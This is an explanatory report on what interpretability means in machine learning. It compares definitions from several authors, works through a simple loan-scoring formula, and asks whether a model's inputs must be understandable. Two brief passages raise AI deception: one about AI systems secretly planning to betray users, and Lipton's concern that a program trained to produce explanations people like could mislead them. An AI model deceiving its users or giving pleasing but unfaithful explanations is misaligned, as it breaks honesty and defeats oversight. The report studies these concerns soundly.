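# What interpretability means, and whether a model's inputs must be understandable too

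## What are a model's inputs and internals, and what is an explanation of them?

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people can understand a model. A model is a function fitted to data that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. Many writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing. Some distinguish the two, but Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that there is still no consensus on the exact definition of either.

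The demand for understanding is strongest when a decision matters to someone. Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that someone denied a loan may want the reasons so they can reapply with a better case or contest a mistaken premise. A loan decision is also one of the simplest settings for seeing a model's parts.

### From records to a score

Suppose an applicant gives a bank twelve payslips and a credit file. Neither can go directly into a formula, so an analyst adds up the payslips, gets $50,000 for the year, and writes this as a = 5, in tens of thousands of dollars. The credit file shows $14,000 outstanding on a car and $6,000 on a credit card, which together make b = 2. These two numbers are the input variables, the quantities that the model uses in its calculation. The analyst leaves out everything else in the documents, such as the employer's name and the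 month when the card balance jumped.

The model is a weighted sum, s = 3a − 2b. For this applicant, the output is a score of 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 11. The 3 and the −2 are the parameters. The bank sets them by training, in which a program goes through past loans with known outcomes and adjusts the two numbers until the scores match who repaid. After that, the parameters stay the same for every applicant, while a and b vary. The bank also needs a rule to turn scores into decisions, such as approving applicants who score 8 or more. This cutoff is separate from the model, but an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" is asking about both.

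Real credit models are fairly similar. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve that turns it into a probability. The inputs that Lipton lists from the company's technical report include the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. FICO divides each of these into ranges and gives every range its own yes-or-no variable. So even in a simple model, an analyst has constructed the inputs and could have constructed them differently.

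Anyone can read the loan model directly. Another $10,000 of income adds 3 points and another $10,000 of debt subtracts 2. The sign of a parameter gives the direction of the effect and its size gives the strength. But Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when input variables move together, the parameters stop being a good guide to what each variable contributes. Income and debt may well move together, since people on higher pay can borrow more. The calculation is still exactly 3a − 2b for every applicant, but it is less safe to treat the 3 as a fact about income and repayment in the world, because training might have produced different parameters that fitted the past loans about as well.

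### Trees, pixels and word fragments

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognised only a small set of models as easy for people to understand: linear models like the one above, lists of rules, and decision trees. A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of tests. A tree for the same bank might first test whether b is above 3. If it is, the bank refuses the applicant. If it isn't, the tree tests whether a is at least 4, and the bank approves those who pass and refuses the rest. The applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 is approved. The parameters are now the two thresholds and the choice of which variable to test at each step, and every path from top to bottom is an if-then rule.

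The tree and the sum take the same inputs and would often lead to the same decision, but they work differently. Raising this applicant's income from $50,000 to $90,000 adds 12 points under the sum but changes nothing under the tree.

An image network, the kind of model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, takes pixels. A colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high reaches the network as 120,000 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every point. The network multiplies these by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the new numbers on to another layer that does the same again. The parameters and all these intermediate values are the network's internals: everything between input and output. After training, some of the intermediate values respond to a recognisable pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Such a pattern is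 a learned feature. (Confusingly, many papers also use "feature" for an input variable like income or debt. The two are very different things, since an analyst chose the income variable and nobody chose the patch of fur.)

A pixel's value has an exact meaning, the amount of red at one point, but Mumuni and Mumuni observe that a pixel on its own gives no useful clue to why the network produced its answer.

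Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into fragments called tokens. The program builds its list of tokens from how often strings of letters occur, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual size of the list at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split, sometimes in odd places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which becomes "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". The model receives only each token's number on the list, and looks up a row of learned values for it. Language models struggled until recently to count the r's in "strawberry" because their input doesn't include the letters. The model outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next, and repeating this step produces a whole reply.

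A concept is a unit of meaning that people already use. Income and debt were concepts long before any bank put them into a formula. Tokens sometimes match concepts, though "ocur" doesn't, and pixels hardly ever do. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters for understanding the model, and much of the dispute over interpretability depends on that question.

### Why having every parameter is not enough

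People often call a model they cannot understand a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it well enough if the company published it.

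Publishing a model's parameters doesn't make the model less complex. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi team announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release all of them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they became public on 26 July and describes the model as the largest open release up to that time. A person who read one parameter a second without stopping would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all. Only about 104 billion are active for any one token, but reading just those would still take about 3,300 years.

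Being able to read every parameter quickly would not be enough to explain a network, however. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) discusses networks that were small by today's standards. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code, and people who study the code understand it. After training, they have all of its millions of parameters, and they can inspect any intermediate value and run any experiment they like. Yet beyond pointing at the parameters and the elementary operations, Lillicrap and Kording write, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". The 3 in the loan model means something by itself because it multiplies income, whereas a parameter deep in a network multiplies an intermediate value that has no name, and the product is added to thousands of others.

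Lillicrap and Kording say that a compact description is missing. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks that handle the everyday world are more like Go, because so much of what they store is miscellaneous facts that no formula will shorten, such as that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. They also report that attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and that the smaller networks were no more readable.

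This argument rests on what people had failed to do by 2019, and the paper acknowledges that somebody may yet find an intermediate language that usefully describes a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do so by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce a network's behaviour. Whether or not that attempt succeeds, it is possible to have a complete record of a calculation without understanding it.

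### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

People can gain some understanding of a model in two broad ways. One is to use a model they can read directly, like the weighted sum or the small tree. Researchers call this transparency, and Lipton distinguishes several senses of the word. The other is to leave the model as it is and use a separate procedure after training to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation.

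Rudin argues for the first wherever the stakes are high. In one example, a program that searches for short lists of rules used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130 factors.

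Sources disagree about how far this case generalises. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general tendency for accuracy to fall as readability rises, while Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. Their views overlap, though, because Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, and Mumuni and Mumuni grant that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Accurate, readable models are much harder to build for pixels and tokens, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can answer questions in English. Post-hoc explanation is appealing in these cases because it leaves the model's performance unchanged.

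One common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its importance to one particular output. A simple method is to remove an input and see how the output changes. Setting the first applicant's debt to zero raises the score from 11 to 15, so debt gets −4. Setting income to zero instead lowers the score from 11 to −4, so income gets 15. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that attribution for text usually gives one number per token. Sun also lists methods that use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. On the loan model, these would give 3 for income and −2 for debt. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and someone who sees only the numbers may not realise which.

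Another kind is the surrogate, a simpler model that someone fits to imitate the original and reads instead. Suppose the bank keeps its weighted sum secret and an outsider offers the small tree as a surrogate. Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how well a surrogate reproduces the original's outputs. The tree's fidelity is imperfect because it passes an applicant with a = 4 and b = 3, who scores 6, below the cutoff of 8, and fails one with a = 9 and b = 4, who scores 19.

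Cases where the tree and the bank's model agree can be more troublesome. Take an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000. The score is 1, so the bank refuses, and the tree also leads to refusal because the debt is over $30,000. That is the sort of reason banks give and most people would accept, but the bank's model contains no such limit. With the same debt and an income of $60,000, the score would have been 10, enough for approval. If the applicant believed the explanation and paid the debt down to $30,000, the score would rise only to 3, and the bank would refuse again. With an income of $30,000, the applicant would need a debt of $5,000 or less to be approved.

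That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what the model does. Rudin describes a more serious instance. Criminal history and age both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate that uses race can match the predictions of a model that never receives race as an input. Someone who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model predicts arrest because a person is black.

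Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it, since nothing about it prompts suspicion. They add that people cannot detect the fault by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also regard labels such as "inherently interpretable" as claims that need checking like any other. Sun keeps both standards, plausibility and faithfulness, and adds a third, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

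Checking the tree took only a few lines of arithmetic because the weighted sum was known. Nobody has an equally short description of what a large network does against which to check an explanation. That leaves two questions. Does understanding a model mean understanding its outputs, its internals, or its inputs as well? And how can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of a model that is too complicated to read?

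## What do researchers mean by "interpretability"?

Depending on what a researcher means by "interpretability", understanding a model can mean understanding its outputs, its internals or its inputs, and many researchers never define the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton reviews the literature and concludes that the word has no settled meaning and that people use it for several distinct ideas. Lipton also considers, but rejects, the possibility that everyone agrees on a definition nobody has written down. Without a settled meaning, Lipton suggests, claims that one model is more interpretable than another may only sound scientific.

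### Why people want interpretability

People can score a model by comparing its predictions with the known answers. Lipton reasons that if they still want an interpretation after seeing the score, they must care about something it doesn't measure. For example, a hiring algorithm should find productive workers and also be ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to express ethics as a number for a training program to maximise.

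Lipton finds five such concerns in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. Trust is the hardest to define. If it meant only confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score would be enough and interpretability would be unnecessary. It could instead mean being comfortable handing control to the model, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that makes mistakes only where they would too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs human supervision.

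People interested in causality hope that the associations in a model, such as one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest hypotheses that scientists can test. Transferability is about whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because doctors had treated the asthma patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of it, and the pattern the model relied on would have disappeared.

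These concerns call for different things. To catch the asthma problem, someone has to see how the model treats asthma. A doctor who wants help with a diagnosis may be satisfied with similar past cases from the model, even though they reveal little about how it works. In Lipton's view, someone contesting an unfair decision needs reasons specific enough to be proven false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

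### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton sorts the proposed solutions into transparency and post-hoc explanation, and finds that "transparency" covers three different properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the loan formula 3a − 2b, but not for a weighted sum of 50,000 inputs. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton points out that human minds are limited enough that the range of times it could mean spans only several orders of magnitude.

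A decision tree can be too large to grasp as a whole even when each prediction is easy to follow. Suppose a balanced tree has 10,000 nodes, about half of them tests and half outcomes. Any one applicant goes through only 12 or 13 tests, which a person could follow in a minute or two, but nobody could keep all 5,000 outcomes in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction.

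Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models whose inputs mean nothing to a reader. Lipton also warns against accepting the intuitive meanings without question. In a linear model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination can change sign depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine.

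Algorithmic transparency concerns training rather than the finished model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for unseen data. Lipton notes that deep networks had no such guarantee.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a weighted sum of 50,000 anonymous inputs has algorithmic transparency, but nobody can work through it by hand or say what any of its parameters means.

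Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models do have more algorithmic transparency, but one with very many inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact network. A linear model also often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, which makes it less decomposable, whereas networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs. When Lipton and two co-authors worked with hospital records, linear models could approach the performance of a recurrent network (a kind that reads data in sequence) only with heavily engineered inputs.

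The argument succeeds against the blanket claim. It is much weaker as a comparison between the models people worry about, because no version of simulatability makes a network with trillions of parameters more interpretable than 3a − 2b.

Humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People give post-hoc explanations of their decisions, and Lipton observes that they may decide by one process and explain by another. Models can also have post-hoc explanations, in the form of text, pictures, accounts of a single output, or similar examples. Lipton counts these as a type of interpretability but is wary of them. College admissions officers have attributed their decisions to qualities like leadership and originality when the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination, and a program that learns to produce explanations people like could mislead them in a similar way.

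### Understandable to whom?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. They think some systems, such as postal sorting machines, don't need to be interpretable, because either mistakes do little harm or long experience has shown that the system works.

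They argue that interpretability is needed when the problem statement is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or write a complete definition of fair lending. A medical system might be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. In such cases, an explanation gives people a chance to notice what the problem statement left out.

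Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers mostly judge interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and propose three levels of testing to replace it:

- Application-grounded tests use real experts and real tasks. Researchers might measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation, and compare this with how much an explanation from another person helps.
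- Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks that don't need experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally grounded tests use no people at all, only a stand-in such as the depth of a tree or the number of parameters that aren't zero. They make sense once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something real.

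The choice of task affects what a study measures. Suppose researchers show people the small decision tree that an outsider offered as a surrogate for the bank's formula. Many people might choose the tree as the better of two explanations, since its rules sound like a bank's. But if they had to predict what happens to an applicant who earns $90,000 and owes $40,000, they would wrongly say that the bank refuses. The formula gives this applicant a score of 19, which is enough for approval. Choosing between explanations mostly measures plausibility, while predicting the output also picks up some failures of faithfulness.

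An explanation that suits one person may not suit another. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can treat them as one chunk. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller but more opaque one. If so, counting parameters is a poor way to measure interpretability, even for models that people can read.

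*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and credits the definition to Biran and Cotton's survey of explanation in machine learning. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) quotes a slightly different version from the same survey, in which a human must be able to understand the system's operations, either by introspection or through an explanation the system produces. A model could be interpretable under the first version but not the second, because an applicant may understand what caused one refusal without understanding most of what the model does.

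Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other, and found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and rarely want a complete list of causes. The applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 scores 1, when the bank requires 8. If the applicant asks why they were refused when a colleague with the same debt and a $60,000 salary got a loan, the answer is income. If they are thinking of a neighbour with the same income and no debts who got a loan, the answer is debt. Both answers are correct and come from the same formula, so someone who hears only "why was I refused?" has to guess which comparison the applicant has in mind.

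Miller also separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. If a bank refuses a loan and says it must lend responsibly, it has justified the refusal, but the applicant still doesn't know what caused it.

### Knowledge about the world, or a model people can read

All of these definitions are about understanding a model or its decisions. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are mainly interested in what people can learn from the model about its subject. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, where "relevant" means that it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. (In the published wording that Beisbart and Räz quote, the relationships can also be ones that the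 model has learned.)

"Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning" sets three standards for an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Relevancy depends on the audience. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genetic model, though the interpretations should be consistent with each other.

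Under this definition, being able to read a model isn't enough. "Each extra $10,000 of income adds 3 points" describes the loan formula perfectly, but if the formula predicts repayment badly, a bank learns almost nothing from the 3 about who repays. Murdoch and colleagues would not trust it as knowledge about lending. They would also refuse to interpret the parameters of a sparse model, one that uses only a few of the available inputs, if small changes in the training data changed which inputs it used. But an auditor checking for discrimination wants to know what the model does to applicants, even if the model is wrong about the world, so descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy.

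Murdoch and colleagues include both models designed to be readable and post-hoc methods under "interpretability", but Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that are readable by design. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors complain that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish designing such a model from explaining a black box. They add that even they find the literature hard to follow, because papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

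"Universally" seems too strong, since Lipton makes that distinction and so do Murdoch and colleagues. But they don't use separate words for its two sides. Under Lipton's broad usage, a company that adds an explanation tool to a network can therefore advertise the system as interpretable, provided it says which sense it means. Under Rudin's usage, adding the tool doesn't make the network any more interpretable.

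### What linear models and trees have in common

Most of the writing on interpretability concerns models that nobody understands. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) instead examines four kinds of model that statisticians already regard as fairly interpretable, to see whether they share some property. Räz limits the question to understanding the function that a trained model computes, for all inputs and not just one, and sets aside how training produced the function and whether it accurately describes the world.

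People can understand a linear model from its formula because each input contributes separately and at a constant rate. Anyone who sees how the function behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere.

This doesn't work for a decision tree. If the bank's tree approves an applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $20,000, we can't infer from that what it does with someone who owes $40,000. To understand a tree, people have to start with the whole. The tests divide the possible applicants into regions, and each region has one outcome. People can understand this division if the tree is small enough to draw, even if they would struggle to describe the regions without the tree.

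Räz looks for a mathematical property that could explain why linear models and decision trees are both easy to understand. Linearity can't explain it, since trees aren't linear. Nor can having an output that changes smoothly, without jumps, or always in the same direction as an input increases, because a small tree can violate all of these. The only functions in both families are constant ones, which would give every applicant the same score. Räz concludes that there are at least two separate ways to understand a model, through the form of the function and through how the model divides up its inputs.

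The other two kinds of model are more flexible. A generalised additive model still adds up the effects of the inputs, but each effect can follow its own curve. The first $10,000 of income might add 5 points and the tenth $10,000 almost nothing. The effect of income still doesn't depend on debt, so a reader can plot a curve for each and study them separately.

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use hinges such as max(0, b − 3), which is zero for anyone who owes up to $30,000 and rises by one for each additional $10,000. MARS can multiply hinges. The product max(0, 5 − a) × max(0, b − 3) is zero unless an applicant earns less than $50,000 and owes more than $30,000, so a model that subtracts it penalises large debts only when income is low. A training program adds such terms up to a limit and then removes the least useful ones. A reader can then group the remaining terms by how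 many inputs they involve and plot those with one or two.

MARS combines features of linear models and trees, but this doesn't settle how to combine the two ways of understanding. MARS uses a formula that weighs accuracy against simplicity to set how many terms to keep. The formula measures simplicity by adding a penalty for extra variables to a penalty for extra splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how much weight each should get, so someone has to choose.

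The four cases suggest that a model becomes harder to understand as it takes more inputs, as it grows, as the curves for single inputs become more complicated, and as the inputs interact in more complicated ways. These four factors don't reduce to a single score. For instance, if researchers ranked models by the number of inputs that interact, small trees would do badly, because a short series of yes-or-no tests can involve many inputs at once. Yet people find small trees easy to understand. Deep networks do badly on all four factors, so Räz easily ranks them low.

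Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability isn't one thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by very different methods, yet they can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, we can say exactly what someone understands about an additive model or a MARS model. People understand all four kinds of model he examines by combining the model's form with pictures of it or its parts.

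They also disagree about the flu example. Räz accepts that linear models depend heavily on which inputs people choose, but treats this as a problem with using a model to understand the world, not with understanding the model. That distinction is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what a bank's formula does, but it wouldn't much help an epidemiologist who wants to know whether vaccines work. Räz studied only models that predict continuous numbers and that people already found readable, so the result is better evidence that readable models differ from each other than it is a guide to models that are harder to read.

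### Do networks already have explanations?

Some philosophers think the confusion comes from treating explanation and understanding as the same thing. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. They apply four standard accounts of scientific explanation to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained and tested it on 58,894 images. In testing, it matched radiologists' ratings across four categories 77% of the time.

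In one of these accounts, which goes back to the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and some particular facts. To explain why the network rated a mammogram as dense, one would list the numbers that represent the image, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable category. The rating follows logically from these premises, and the deduction is valid even though the list is enormous. Erasmus and colleagues argue that explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms also remain explanations when they become more complex, though the added complexity may make them worse.

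Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, though understanding also depends partly on the person. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means replacing an explanation that someone finds hard to understand with an easier one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. Someone who only cares about positive inputs can replace "it outputs |x|" with "it outputs x", which is simpler and just as true for those inputs. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation because it covers only some of what the original explained. An interpretation can also approximate the original, as when someone fits a small decision tree to a network's outputs, or keep its structure and put it in more familiar terms. Some interpretations change only the explanation itself, while others also change the description of what is being explained, for example by replacing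 an unexplained variable v with "radiologically white tissue".

Beisbart and Räz object that this distinction is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if every network already were. And researchers who try to interpret a network usually want to understand the model, not simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding.

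The two sides disagree about whether a full list of a model's weights and inputs should be called an explanation. Neither disputes that the list determines the output, or that nobody can understand such a list for a large network. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their view allows many explanations that people would call bad. For example, a bank that answered a refused applicant with a file of several billion parameters would, on their account, have explained the refusal. Their definition of interpretation is useful even to someone who rejects this view, because it focuses on how a simple explanation relates to the complicated one it replaces.

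Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also builds on understanding, but defines each term relative to a stakeholder, such as a developer or an applicant. A model is interpretable for a stakeholder who can understand it to a sufficient degree. Fleisher defines "transparent" in the same way. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if it comes with a post-hoc method whose output puts them in a position to understand why the model made its decision. For Fleisher, someone understands a decision if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation. A feeling of insight is not enough. For example, an applicant who understands a refusal should be able to work out what would have changed it.

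This single definition covers the secret formulas and overcomplicated networks that Rudin calls black boxes, as well as a published formula that some applicants can't read. Its weak point is the phrase "to a sufficient degree", because Fleisher doesn't say how much understanding is enough, and Räz's results suggest that there is no single scale on which to set a threshold. Beisbart and Räz offer a way to keep such definitions from becoming a matter of taste. Different people ask different questions about a model, but whether a given question has a correct answer is a matter of fact.

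### Is the concept needed at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as finding bias or justifying the use of a model. Each of those goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and some can be met without interpreting the model. In Krishnan's view, treating interpretability as the problem to solve therefore rules out good solutions.

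Beisbart and Räz reply that Krishnan draws this conclusion too quickly. They suggest that interpretability might be valuable in itself, but concede that the obvious argument for this, that understanding is a goal of science, fails because scientists don't want to understand just anything. Their better reply compares interpretability to money, which people also want for the sake of other things. It would be strange to stop caring about money just because one could list everything one wants to buy. Understanding a model may similarly help with many goals at once, including problems that nobody has thought to list. That fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim that people need explanations when they can't write the problem down completely. But it doesn't refute Krishnan when the goal is clear and there is a more direct way to reach it.

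Casper, an interpretability researcher, takes the more direct way seriously in the blog post *EIS II*, which opens with a parable about a real incident in 2015, when a Google image service labelled black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, traces the neurons that seem responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis. When another researcher edits the network accordingly, it starts to classify gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices how few black people are in the training data and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem.

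Casper concludes that "interpretability" is not an important term for an engineer. A test score, an input that makes the model fail, a bias in the dataset and a hypothesis about particular neurons may all help someone improve a model, and people should judge them by the same standard. The parable illustrates this view but is weak evidence for it, because Casper made up both outcomes. A commenter on the post pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least until 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla.

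Casper also considers the objection that mechanistic work is uniquely suited to finding AI systems that secretly plan to betray their users. Casper replies that much of the harm AI could do involves no deception, and that other methods can help with deception too. These are good reasons not to favour one method automatically. But if a test score counts as interpretability, the word no longer refers to Lipton's starting point, which is what people still want to know after seeing the score.

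### Three models under five definitions

The definitions can be compared by applying each one to a sparse linear model with five inputs such as income and debt, the balanced tree with 10,000 nodes, and a large language model. The verdicts below are this report's own, since the definitions' authors did not discuss these examples.

| What "interpretable" requires | Sparse linear model | Tree with 10,000 nodes | Large language model |
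|---|---|---|---|
| A person can work through it (simulatability, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) | Yes | One decision, yes; the whole tree, no | No |
| Every part has an intuitive meaning (decomposability, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes, if the inputs do | No |
| An observer can understand the cause of a decision (Miller) | Yes | Largely, by following one path | Only as far as a trustworthy explanation exists |
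| It yields relevant knowledge for an audience (Murdoch and colleagues) | Only if it predicts well and its parameters are stable | Perhaps, if someone can find a useful pattern in 5,000 outcomes | Perhaps, through post-hoc methods |
| Someone can turn its explanation into a more understandable one (Erasmus and colleagues) | Yes, trivially | Yes, by keeping only one path | Yes in principle, for some of its outputs |

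## Must a model's inputs be understandable for the model to be interpretable?

Even a short linear model is decomposable only if the reader understands its inputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton acknowledges that this idea of interpretability is popular, but warns that "we shouldn't accept it blindly".

All the inputs in Lipton's flu example are readable, so the warning isn't about unreadable inputs. The parameter for vaccination can change sign depending on which other inputs the model has. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 2% of the vaccinated and 4% of the unvaccinated do. If vaccination is the only input, a linear model gives it a parameter of +7.2 percentage points, because most of the vaccinated people are old. If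 age is also an input, the parameter becomes −6. Readers know what "vaccinated" means in both models, but could easily draw opposite conclusions about vaccines from them.

So readable inputs aren't enough. It is harder to say whether a model can be interpretable without them.

### One formula, three sets of inputs

The bank's loan formula, s = 3a − 2b, uses income a and debt b, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose an analyst stores two other numbers instead, u = a + b and v = a − b. Then a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, and the formula becomes:

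s = 3(u + v)/2 − 2(u − v)/2 = 0.5u + 2.5v

Now suppose the bank renames u and v as x₁ and x₂ and doesn't tell anyone what they stand for. For the applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, the three versions look like this:

| Inputs | Formula | Values | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | s = 3a − 2b | a = 5, b = 2 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Their sum and difference | s = 0.5u + 2.5v | u = 7, v = 3 | 3.5 + 7.5 = 11 |
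| Unnamed | s = 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ | x₁ = 7, x₂ = 3 | 3.5 + 7.5 = 11 |

The three versions give every applicant the same score and take the same amount of work to calculate, so they are equally simulatable. In all of them, each input contributes to the score separately and at a constant rate.

The second version is already harder to understand, though. The difference v is roughly what would be left of a year's income after paying off every debt, but hardly anyone has a use for u, the sum of income and debt. Another $10,000 of debt adds 0.5 points through u and takes away 2.5 through v, so the applicant loses 2 points, as before. But since u includes debt and has a positive parameter, a reader might think the bank rewards borrowing.

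Feature attributions change too. Setting each input to zero in turn gives attributions of 15 for income and −4 for debt in the first version, but 3.5 for u and 7.5 for v in the second. Both pairs are correct, but an applicant who saw only the second pair wouldn't learn that debt had counted against them.

With the third version, a reader can still calculate the score and answer some what-if questions. The applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 has x₁ = 7 and x₂ = −1, and scores 1 when the bank requires 8. To reach 8 with x₁ still at 7, x₂ would have to rise to 1.8. The applicant can't act on this without knowing that it means earning $44,000 and owing $26,000.

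### The case for readable inputs

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) makes readable inputs part of the definition of an interpretable model. Every input must have a meaning that needs no further explanation and is clear to the user from established practice. Income and debt pass this test, but their sum probably doesn't. However, the definition allows transformed inputs if someone maps them back to the original ones in a way people can understand. The second and third versions could therefore meet the input requirement if the bank published the definitions of u and v.

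The smallest unit that people can interpret depends on the data. In a table, it is usually a column, such as age or blood pressure. In text, Guidotti and colleagues say it is a word or phrase, not a fragment of a word. In an image, it is a group of pixels that forms a recognisable shape. A taxi's coordinates make sense once someone draws the route on a map.

These units are easy to lose by accident. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate their definitions with invented data on Covid-19 patients, whose lung capacities are in litres, such as 3.2 or 4.5. They then subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, which is routine, so the patient whose diagnosis they explain has a lung capacity of 0.097. A doctor would need the average and the standard deviation to turn that back into litres.

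They also assume that people can find or construct readable inputs for any kind of data, which is a big assumption for photographs and text.

One good reason to place some requirement on a model's inputs is that otherwise people could make any model "interpretable" by moving the complicated part from the formula into the inputs. For example, if w is the output of a network with a trillion parameters, the model s = w is very simple and has only one input, but reading it teaches nobody anything about the network.

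### Interpretability as a matter of translation

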